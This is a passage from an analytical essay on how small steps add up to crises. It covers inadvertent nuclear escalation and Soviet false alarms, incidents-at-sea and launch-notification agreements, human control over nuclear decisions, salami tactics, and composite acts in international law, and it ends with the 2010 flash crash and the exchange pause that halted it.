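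Conventional and nuclear systems still overlap. Acton (2018) gives the example of Russian early-warning radars, which also track objects in space. The United States might attack them to protect its satellites, and Russia might conclude that it was about to lose its nuclear forces. In 2019 the Pentagon first acknowledged that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could also degrade China's control of its nuclear ones, according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*.

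Scholars disagree about how likely a conventional war between China and the United States is to lead to inadvertent nuclear escalation. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that China might reasonably fear for its deterrent during such a war and see limited nuclear use as its least bad response. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* calls the risk "extremely low", mainly because of how well China's nuclear forces could survive and how China controls them. The disagreement depends mainly on what Chinese leaders would believe about their own forces in the middle of a war, when their information would be poor.

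There is little direct evidence. Ukraine struck a Russian early-warning radar in 2024 and Russian long-range bombers in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only mildly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had no reason to expect a nuclear strike from it to follow. The same attacks by the United States would be much more alarming.

### How close the danger was

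Sagan thinks that complicated organisations produce dangerous interactions that nobody foresees, and that the absence of a nuclear accident is weaker evidence of safety than people assume. Lewis and Pelopidas (2014) reach a similar conclusion from a set of near misses in *Too Close for Comfort*. They say that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

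Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, is less alarmed about the best-known Soviet cases. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reassesses the night of 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported several American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found no visual confirmation and reported a false alarm. In the usual telling, this averted a nuclear war. Podvig thinks that story exaggerates the danger, because of what would have had to happen next:

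- The General Staff would have had to accept the alarm as real and contact the political leaders.
- The leaders would have had to issue a preliminary command, which only made it physically possible to transmit a launch order.
- They would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
- Only then would they have decided whether to launch.

Petrov was near the start of this chain. The alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically, before his assessment did, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on it. Even if they had been, they would at most have issued the preliminary command. If Petrov had judged the alarm to be real, someone else would probably have recognised it as false.

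Podvig's other examples follow the same pattern. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training exercise on the live computer to impress a visiting official, and sent a simulated Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody activated the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty missile command centres. All but one recognised the mistake, and that one could have done little damage because it only put its unit on alert.

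The disagreement is partly about what counts as a near miss. There were many if the term means that one safeguard failed, but most of Podvig's cases don't qualify if it means that only one safeguard was left. Analysts have to make the same distinction when they draw fault trees of nuclear war, which are diagrams of the failures that must coincide for one to start. But they can multiply small chances of failure only if the safeguards fail independently, and Sagan argues that in a crisis they may not. Podvig accepts that false alarms are more dangerous in a crisis, and that nuclear command systems are complex enough to fail in ways nobody can predict.

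His account also makes the Vandenberg launch of 1962 look less dangerous. The Soviet Union's early long-range missiles stood on duty without their warheads, which a separate organisation kept in storage, so even a badly mistaken leader could not have replied at once. His account is less reassuring about the B-59 incident that year, because crews took custody of naval nuclear weapons when they went to sea, and the submarine therefore lacked most of the safeguards that protected the world in 1983. Savitsky would still have needed two other officers to confirm his order, according to Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive.

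Podvig warns that the Soviet record is fragmentary. His conclusion also relies on the Soviet plan to absorb the first explosions before retaliating, and that procedure may be changing. Russia's published doctrine now allows nuclear use once it receives reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig isn't sure that actual practice has changed. If it has, there are fewer safeguards against a false alarm leading to nuclear use than there were in 1983.

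### Rules for single links

After 1962, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up missile tests, reconnaissance flights or submarine hunting, which both wanted for reasons that had little to do with any particular crisis. They looked instead for links in the chain of escalation that they could regulate.

The first was communication. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. An Air Force general later recalled McNamara shouting during the U-2 incident that the president must get on the hotline, which didn't exist yet. A hotline gives leaders a chance to explain a stray plane before the other side reacts, but it doesn't forbid any operation. Lewis and Pelopidas consider it partly an illusion, since leaders who distrust each other may not believe what they hear and may have only minutes to decide. A hotline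 is also useless if a leader doesn't know what his own forces are doing, and Kennedy didn't know about Maultsby's flight for more than an hour and a half on 27 October.

During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and planes followed each other around the oceans, and their crews harassed one another at close range by blocking ships' paths, flying low overhead and pretending to attack. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber making repeated passes near the carrier USS Essex crashed into the sea, killing its crew. The United States proposed talks that year, the Soviet Union accepted in late 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 (U.S. Naval Institute, *Revisit Incidents at Sea*).

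In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo (2012) sets out the rules of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Ships may shadow each other but must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships, or shine lights at a ship's bridge. Aircraft may not perform aerobatics over ships, and both ships and aircraft must take particular care around a ship that is launching or recovering planes. Nearly all of these rules govern individual steps. A captain can obey them by looking at his own ship and the one beside it, without knowing what the rest of either navy is doing.

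The agreement also included an annual review, which worked more like a path rule. Delegations from the two navies met each year to go through the incidents. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when some form of Soviet harassment began to look like a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped" (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In spring 1980, the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations around a single ship, the USS Harlan County, and the US Navy's top officer considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser pointed out that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the Americans went to Moscow but declined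 the more lavish entertainment.

The evidence that the agreement reduced incidents is weaker than it sounds. Pedrozo says that they fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years, but he took those figures from a 2009 article by a retired admiral, not from navy records. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also says that the number dropped substantially during the first decade. The total depends on what each navy chose to call an incident. Relations between the two countries also improved in 1972 for other reasons, so some of the decline might have happened without the agreement.

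The better evidence of the agreement's effect comes from periods when relations were bad. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships trying to recover the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and according to the American fleet commander, the harassment stopped. This at least suggests that the agreement helped restrain the two navies.

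The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement did not stop all dangerous encounters. Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. In April 2016, Russian jets flew past the destroyer USS Donald Cook, at one point within an estimated 30 feet, and two months later both countries reaffirmed the agreement, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported. At American insistence, the agreement contained no rules for encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. It also binds only armed forces, so a state can use civilian vessels to harass ships instead. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China partly for that reason, since most of the harassment of American ships there came from civilian agencies and fishing or cargo vessels. In 2009, two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, stopped directly in front of the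 USNS Impeccable.

Two later agreements cover incidents much like the first two of 1962. Under the 1988 agreement on launch notifications, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the date, launch area and impact area. Tests continue under this agreement. Such a notice would have covered the Vandenberg launch, and writing it might have prompted someone in Washington to ask whether the test was wise that week. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest, clearly defined notification agreements between two states have lasted, while broad, intrusive systems often fail.

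The 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities covers troops, ships and planes that operate near each other in peacetime. Among other things, it sets out how to make contact when someone enters the other side's territory by mistake, as Maultsby did. It also restricts dangerous uses of lasers and harmful interference with the other side's command networks. Such interference comes close to Posen's mechanism, but the agreement applies only in peacetime, and attacks on command networks are most likely once a war has started. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* examines this agreement and the 1972 one as possible guides for US-Russian relations today.

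Advance notice of an event is only useful if it reaches the people who might misread the event. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch in advance. A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket, which was much larger than any previously launched from that site, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre, had never received the notice. The surfacing instructions of 1962 were also lost somewhere between the Soviet Foreign Ministry and the submarines.

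The next day, Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident, and the story became famous as a narrow escape. Podvig doubts the story. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Even if Yeltsin used his briefcase, nobody claims that he issued the preliminary command. Norway nevertheless changed its notification procedures, which was sensible regardless of how close the danger had been.

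### Keeping a human in the decision

More recent commitments cover the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. In the 1980s, Soviet officials had discussed a mode in which a reserve command post would launch automatically once it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Podvig reports that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated this way.

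These commitments allow much of the process to be automated, as long as a human makes the final decision. In 1983, a computer identified missiles in the satellite data, and the system passed the alarm up the chain of command before Petrov had given his opinion. The American, British and French wording goes further than the Chinese-American wording because it also covers what informs the decision, but it doesn't specify how much a person must check for himself. Petrov had a separate visual picture to look at and good reason to distrust a new system. An officer with a more reliable system, less time and no independent source of information might approve whatever the computer reported. The question of how much a person must check also arises with language models, which researchers have already put in charge of countries in simulated nuclear crises.

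In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent's version covers all military decisions, not only nuclear ones as the 2024 statement did. It may demand less, though, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

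## Small encroachments between states and the law that counts them together

Nobody planned the combination of a missile test, a lost spy plane and a submarine hunt in October 1962, but a state can also take small steps on purpose, to gain something its rivals would fight for if it tried to take it all at once. The name for this method, salami tactics, comes from Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader who boasted in the 1940s of cutting away his opponents in slices.

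### Why nobody fights over a slice

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a child must have invented salami tactics. The child's parents tell him not to go in the water, so he sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up, which gets no more of him wet. Then he wades about, drifting a little deeper, and before long they are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

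Most promises to defend something are weak because nobody can define them exactly. A government that has promised to defend its border will not start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across it, so a rival can test the promise by stopping a convoy or flying over the border. The rival calls the act a mistake if anyone resists. Otherwise, it repeats the act and soon treats it as a right.

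An invented example shows why the defender keeps giving way. Suppose a territory is worth 100 units to him, a war would do him as much harm as losing 30 units, and his rival takes one unit at a time. A war would save whatever he still holds but would not recover what he has lost. He would fight for the whole territory, but no single slice is worth a war. After 70 slices he holds only 30 units, and he would no longer gain by fighting, even to save all of them.

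He can look ahead. If he thinks letting the first slice go gives his rival more than about a 30 percent chance of taking all the rest, fighting now is better than never fighting. But he can also wait for the second slice and decide then. He loses only one more unit by waiting, and the same is true at each later slice. The self-torturer had this problem too, but nobody chose the size of his steps to keep him from stopping.

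Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, puts similar reasoning into a formal model. One state changes the facts without its rival's consent, and the rival then either accepts the change or retaliates. The rival should accept if retaliating would hurt it more than losing the present and future influence it could expect to save. The tactic is therefore most attractive when retaliation would hurt the rival badly, changes are easy to make and hard to reverse, and the state expects further gains that its rival does not fear. A state that wants more has a reason to claim that it is satisfied, or that private citizens acted without its knowledge, but each new change makes such claims harder to believe.

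The method is common. Since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by seizing it than by threatening another state into giving it up, according to a count by the political scientist Dan Altman that Maass cites. Maass's own cases are the American annexation of Florida in the 1810s and Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine up to 2021. Russia's outright invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that a state that has kept to small steps may later take a large one.

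Not all of these slices were acceptable steps. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was illegal whatever came before or after it, and other governments let it stand because reversing it would have required too great a sacrifice. The argument from acceptable steps applies better to patrols, fishing, and building on land a state already holds, all of which states do every day.

Small steps also fail sometimes. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realising that American patience was limited. Nor does the use of small steps show that a course of action is wrong, since the side applying gradual pressure may be in the right. In June 1945, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, contrary to Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would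 get no more American supplies until it withdrew. No single day without supplies was worth a fight, and the French gave way.

### Drawing a line where nothing marks one

Schelling's main remedy was a conspicuous line. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of excerpts from another chapter of Schelling's book, includes his explanation of why neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War. He argued that "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where, and against whom, which enemies cannot negotiate in the middle of a war, while "no gas" needed no negotiation. He thought the same of nuclear weapons, because if a government allows itself ten, it is hard to explain why it should not use eleven.

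The line need not mark a jump in harm, as long as both sides can tell a new kind of act from more of the same. A small nuclear bomb may do about as much damage as ordinary explosives of equal force, but everybody treats the two differently. A river or a national boundary makes a good limit in a war, and if nothing better is available, a line of latitude will do, because it is on everybody's map.

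In the example with 100 units, suppose the defender has publicly drawn a line and would lose reputation worth 40 units if he let a rival cross it. The slice just beyond the line is still worth only one unit, but by giving it up he would now lose 41, more than he would lose by going to war. If the rival knows this, he will probably stop at the line. The defender has replaced a path rule with a step rule, since he now only has to watch the line instead of adding up his losses.

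A line can also grow stronger the longer states respect it. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, and Schelling thought this precedent did much to create the later reluctance to use them anywhere. He observed that a government that wanted to be free to use them later would have had good reason to use some in Korea, even without a military need.

A rival can also learn from a line how far he can go. Schelling suggested that where no clear line is available, a reputation for occasionally reacting to something minor may help, because then no small trespass is entirely safe. This might work for a landlord, but it seems dangerous between nuclear powers, because the rival may mistake the unexpected reaction for an unprovoked attack.

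Schelling explains why a line is useful once people believe in it. It is harder to explain why a rational defender would fight when someone crosses it. MacIntosh takes up this question in *We Have Met the Grey Zone and He is Us*, a chapter on "grey zone" attacks, which are hostile acts between states that stop short of open war. In the chapter's example, a thief steals one penny from you, and punishing him would be more trouble than the penny is worth. He then steals another. If you never respond, he will take everything, but nothing about the pennies determines which theft you should punish.

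Some series of this kind are easy to deal with. If you are getting richer faster than he can steal, you may reasonably ignore him. If you can calculate when your total losses will exceed the cost of stopping him, you should act just before that point. If you know that disaster lies ahead but have no idea where, MacIntosh would have you act at once. The difficult case is one in which some totals are clearly tolerable and others clearly are not, with no sharp boundary between them.

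He proposes choosing a point within the clearly tolerable range, by tossing a coin if necessary, and then starting to care about it. You might decide that the theft of the two-hundredth penny will be an outrage. If you merely planned to act at that point, you would reach it with the same reasons for delay as before. But once you have come to see that theft as an outrage, you prefer to act.

MacIntosh wants the action to be the best choice when the time comes, which it will be if the person's values have changed. This differs from Quinn's planned stopping points and from the view of the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, who thinks a rational person will sometimes do something that is not the best choice at that moment because it belongs to the best overall course.

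People probably can't decide to be outraged in this way. Governments can do something similar by passing a law, signing a treaty or stationing troops at the line, so that they actually have more to lose by backing down. MacIntosh also recommends clear plans and lines of authority, because during a slow series of attacks each agency may assume that another will respond. He advises keeping a tally, because an attacker who pauses between attacks can make each one look isolated.

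The danger is that the rival can do the same. If the thief decides that he was always entitled to the pennies and that your resistance is the outrage, you have both committed yourselves to fight. MacIntosh compares this to two teenagers driving at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. He thinks the way out is a bargain in which each side comes to value the other's success if the other does the same. That would work, but states that trusted each other that much would have little need of lines.

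A line is therefore most useful when both sides can accept it and can see it before anyone reaches it. Drawing a new one during a dispute may start the war it was supposed to prevent.

### Whether ordinary statecraft adds up to war

Governments form alliances, build up their armed forces and stand firm in disputes, often in the hope of preventing war. According to the steps-to-war theory, these measures tend to make war more likely when two states are already quarrelling over territory. Each government sees the other's precautions as a threat and takes more of its own, and people who oppose compromise gain influence on both sides.

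*Assessing the Steps to War* (Senese and Vasquez, 2005) tested the theory with the Correlates of War project's data on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Senese and Vasquez expected war to become more likely as states with a territorial dispute also acquired relevant alliances, a history of repeated disputes, and an arms race. *The Steps to War*, their later book, covered disputes from 1816 to 2001, divided into the years before 1946, the Cold War, and the years after it. They found that the likelihood of war increases significantly as the risk factors combine, most clearly in the years before 1946. During the Cold War, alliances did not raise the risk in the same way, perhaps because both blocs had nuclear weapons.

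The size of such effects depends heavily on how researchers count cases, as an older debate about arms races shows. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between great powers since the early nineteenth century. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. But he had counted many pairs of enemies in the two world wars as separate cases, so a single war could appear several times. When Paul Diehl recounted in 1983, using different definitions, a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual arms build-up led to war, and ten of the thirteen wars began without such a build-up.

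A more basic objection is that states arm and seek allies when they expect trouble, so alliances and arms races may accompany war without causing it. Researchers can compare disputes over similar issues, but they cannot measure everything a frightened government knew.

Selection bias makes this worse because these studies include only disputes that have already become militarised. If an alliance deters a rival, no dispute occurs and the success never enters the data. Suppose alliances prevent nine disputes out of ten, and the tenth rival is determined to fight. In the records, alliances will then seem to lead to war even though they kept the peace in most cases. Later research also casts doubt on the expected order of the steps, from contested territory to a militarised dispute to a lasting rivalry. This sequence turns out to be uncommon, and rivalries often begin at the same time as the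 territorial claims.

The research is more useful for warning of war than for deciding what to forbid. If two states have a disputed border, an arms race and a history of confrontations, the risk of war is probably well above normal, whatever the exact causes. But that doesn't mean either state would be safer without its allies. Settling the border looks more promising, because the theory treats territory as the underlying quarrel, and a settlement lets both states keep their armies and alliances.

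### Composite acts in the law of state responsibility

Article 15 of the Articles on State Responsibility is international law's general rule on wrongs that consist of many acts. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted the Articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Article 15 covers "a series of actions or omissions defined in aggregate as wrongful," which the Commission calls a composite act. The Commission's examples include genocide, apartheid, crimes against humanity, and systematic racial discrimination.

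The breach occurs when a state commits the act that, together with the earlier ones, is enough to make up the wrong. That act need not be the last in the series. Once the breach has occurred, it extends back to the first act and continues for as long as the state keeps repeating such acts.

Suppose a treaty forbids systematic discrimination against foreign traders, and a state takes one discriminatory measure a month from January to May. If a court decides that four measures are enough to be systematic, the breach occurs in April and covers the whole period from January to May. If the treaty came into force only in February, the breach can't begin before then, and the court would have to decide whether the measures from February onwards were enough on their own. It could still use the January measure as evidence of the state's intent.

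The Commission reaches back to the first act because otherwise a state would answer only for the acts that came after it had crossed the threshold, and the prohibition would lose much of its effect. This may seem unfair, because in January nobody could have said that the state was breaking this rule, and the Commission accepts that the status of the first act is uncertain until enough others follow. It is less unfair than it looks, because the treaty already existed when the state took the first of the measures that count, and the state decided whether to take the rest.

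Article 15 only determines when a wrong took place, and some other rule must first define the series as a wrong. The European Court of Human Rights considered a series that lacked such a definition in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), where Ireland complained of a practice of ill-treating detainees in Northern Ireland. The Court held that a practice was an accumulation of similar breaches and not a separate violation. Calling it a practice did have procedural advantages, because Ireland did not have to show that the victims had first tried the local courts in every case. By the same reasoning, a series of lawful acts would not have added up to a violation.

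A crime against humanity, by contrast, is a separate wrong from the killings or deportations that make it up, but those acts are almost always terrible and illegal in themselves. Article 15 does not require this, and a treaty could treat a series of entirely lawful steps as a wrong. But in the best-known examples, international law has used composite acts to recognise that many wrongs together amount to a greater one, which is much easier to accept than the idea that many innocent acts amount to a wrong.

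Early steps towards a wrong don't necessarily count as breaches either. Between November 1991 and October 1992, Czechoslovakia built works on its own territory that would let it divert the Danube without Hungary's consent. Hungary could see where the construction was leading, but the International Court of Justice treated it as preparation. The Court held that Czechoslovakia breached its obligations to Hungary only when it dammed the river, because until then it could still have abandoned the scheme.

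International law has no general rule that makes gradual expansion wrongful as a whole. The international tribunal that ruled on the South China Sea in 2016 mostly examined particular acts and claims. It held, for example, that China had acted unlawfully by building an artificial island at Mischief Reef, in an area where only the Philippines had the right to authorise construction. China rejected the ruling and kept the island.

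### Adding up small attacks

Whether small attacks count together also matters when a state wants to answer them with force. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and that a frontier incident does not. If each raid is judged separately, an attacker could send a small raiding party every week without ever giving its victim the right to fight back.

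The accumulation-of-events doctrine would close this gap by treating a connected series of small attacks as a single armed attack. The Court has never clearly accepted or rejected it. In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States argued that it was defending Honduras and Costa Rica, among others, against Nicaraguan incursions. The Court said it knew too little about them to decide whether they amounted, "singly or collectively," to an armed attack. Its use of "collectively" suggests it thought attacks could sometimes be added together.

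The Court came closer to the question in *Oil Platforms* (2003). In October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the American-flagged tanker *Sea Isle City*, and the United States destroyed two Iranian oil platforms in response. The following April, the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, and the United States attacked more platforms along with Iranian warships. It defended both operations by citing a series of Iranian attacks on shipping. The Court found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile or laid the mine. It added that, leaving aside who was responsible, the incidents did not seem to amount to an armed attack on the United States even when taken cumulatively.

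The Court evidently thought the total worth considering, but acts can be counted together against a state only if that state is responsible for them. In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the Court said that a series of attacks on Uganda, even if regarded as cumulative, was not attributable to the Congolese state.

Critics object that the doctrine permits large replies to small provocations. If ten raids kill two people each, a state may claim the right to respond as if to one attack that killed twenty, in a single operation at a time it chooses. The other side will put that operation at the start of its own list, so each government will have an accurate but incomplete list of attacks to avenge. In 1964, Britain bombed a fort at Harib in Yemen after a series of incursions into territory it controlled in South Arabia, and called the bombing self-defence. The UN Security Council deplored the bombing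 and condemned reprisals as incompatible with the Charter.

Supporters reply that a victim who may answer only the latest raid can never stop the next one. The Italian jurist Roberto Ago, who had led much of the Commission's early work on state responsibility, argued in 1980 that a state suffering successive attacks may take a single, much larger action to end them. But one can accept that ten raids together amount to an armed attack, and so justify self-defence, and still insist that the reply do no more than is necessary to prevent further raids. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court held that the April operation was disproportionate as a response to a mine that had damaged one ship and killed nobody. With that limit, the doctrine seems reasonable to me only while the threat continues, because force used after the raids have ended can't prevent them.

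For international law to judge a series of acts as a single wrong, a rule must cover the series as a whole, the acts must be linked, and the wrong must have a date.

| | Genocide | A series of small attacks | Gradual encroachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule naming the aggregate | The Genocide Convention | Disputed | Usually none |
| Link between the acts | Intent to destroy a group | The same responsible state and a continuing campaign | Often a pattern that the state denies |
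| Date | When the acts satisfy the definition, then back to the first | When the attacks together become grave enough | None until a rule sets a limit |

States can agree on a clear limit, but they have to choose the right one. In 2002, China and the Southeast Asian states declared that they would refrain from inhabiting then-uninhabited islands and reefs in the South China Sea. The declaration was not legally binding, but it set a clear limit with a fixed starting date, and a government could check any step against it. From 2013, China built large artificial islands on reefs it had occupied before 2002. The declaration limited which reefs a state could occupy, but not what it could build on them.

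## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and the trading pauses that followed

The steps in a territorial dispute may be months apart, so governments at least have time to notice them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down that day, fell another 5 or 6 percent in under five minutes and then recovered most of the loss within about twenty. No news explained either movement, and nobody had planned the crash. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

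### Thirteen minutes of ordinary trading

The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract was then worth about $50,000, and all trading was electronic, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

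At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to insure shares it owned, since a profit on the futures would offset its losses if share prices fell. Funds routinely do this. The order was unusually large, but the company had sold as many contracts before.

The program was set to sell 9 percent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If the market had traded 10,000 contracts in that minute, the target would be 900. Sellers commonly tie sales to volume as a precaution, because a seller who remains a small part of the market is less likely to push the price down.

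The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds and rarely hold much. Other investors can usually trade at once because these firms take the other side. But once the firms had bought as many contracts as they wanted, they began to resell them, often to one another. The investigators found that in 14 seconds shortly before 2:45:28, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

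Every resale added to the volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster, even though few of the buyers wanted to keep the contracts. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program set to sell 9 percent of volume sells 4,500 a minute instead of 900. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using methods that also took account of price and time.

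Meanwhile, arbitrageurs bought E-minis, which had become cheap, and sold either the shares in the index or a fund that holds them. Such trading is normally useful because it keeps prices in the two markets in line. That afternoon it also spread the selling from Chicago to New York.

Buyers then withdrew, and at 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 E-minis, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. No rule required anyone to buy E-minis, and a firm that sees prices moving for no known reason has good reason to stop trading until it has checked its data.

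Some individual shares fell furthest a few minutes later. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level, and the crash triggered these when hardly anyone was buying. Some orders were filled at placeholder quotes, such as an offer to buy at one cent, which dealers posted because they were required to quote some price and never expected to honour. The consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 a share at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40.

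There is unusually good evidence that the fast traders were behaving normally. In another paper, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, from more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. These 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their holdings had the same relationship to prices during the crash as before it. A supervisor who compared these firms with their usual behaviour would have found nothing to stop, although shortly before 2:45:28 they sold about 2,000 contracts in a hurry and the price fell much further.

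### Whether one step was to blame

Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", and the market had absorbed the big sale program's orders for nearly ten minutes before prices collapsed. Both points count against the objection that the sale was itself an unacceptable step because a program that ignores price will go on selling when there are almost no buyers. If that objection were right, a rule about individual steps would be enough, and exchanges could require every such program to have a minimum price.

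*The Flash Crash*, a paper by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the seller dependent on whoever was still buying in Chicago. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, also report that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. On this account, arbitrageurs did the most harm when they stopped trading. This is compatible with the regulators' account, since arbitrageurs could have spread the selling at first and withdrawn later.

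In 2015 the US government accused another trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to the crash from west London by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. One of his programs typically placed five sell orders a little above the market price and moved them within half a second whenever the price moved, so that they were unlikely to result in a trade. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted that he turned this program on about 14 times on 6 May 2010 and that, while it ran, its orders averaged more than 20 percent of the sell side of the market.

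Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud, for a scheme that ran from 2009 to 2014 and earned him at least $12.9 million, and to spoofing on one day in March 2014. He did not admit to causing the crash. After his plea, he helped the government identify other market cheats, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

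If Sarao's orders helped to cause the crash, the chain contained a step that was wrong in itself. Congress expressly outlawed spoofing in July 2010. The ban prevents no useful trading, because no honest trader needs to place orders that he has already decided to cancel. But it is awkward to enforce, because honest traders also cancel orders all day, and spoofing differs only in what the trader intended when he placed the order.

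The crash probably would have happened even without Sarao's orders. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the market's waiting orders to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They think the large sale and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash. They cannot rule out that some firms' programs detected such orders and withdrew because of them. But they add that in such a fragile market, any of millions of actions could have set off the crash, and nobody could have foreseen which.

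### A pause of five seconds

The CME had an automatic safeguard against chains of stop orders, in which each forced sale lowers the price enough to set off the next. If such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a percent, the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day.

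The safeguard paused trading at 2:45:28. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised, and the E-mini soon began to rise. Waddell & Reed's program continued to sell during the recovery until it had sold its remaining 40,000 contracts. The exchange had interrupted the process by which one sale led to the next, but had not forbidden anyone to sell.

No one had to know what was causing the crash for the safeguard to work, because it depended only on the orders waiting in the exchange's computers. Economists were still arguing about the cause years later. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear power plants because both are tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time to intervene. The five-second pause was a long time for a trading program, and it gave potential buyers a chance to find out that nothing had happened.

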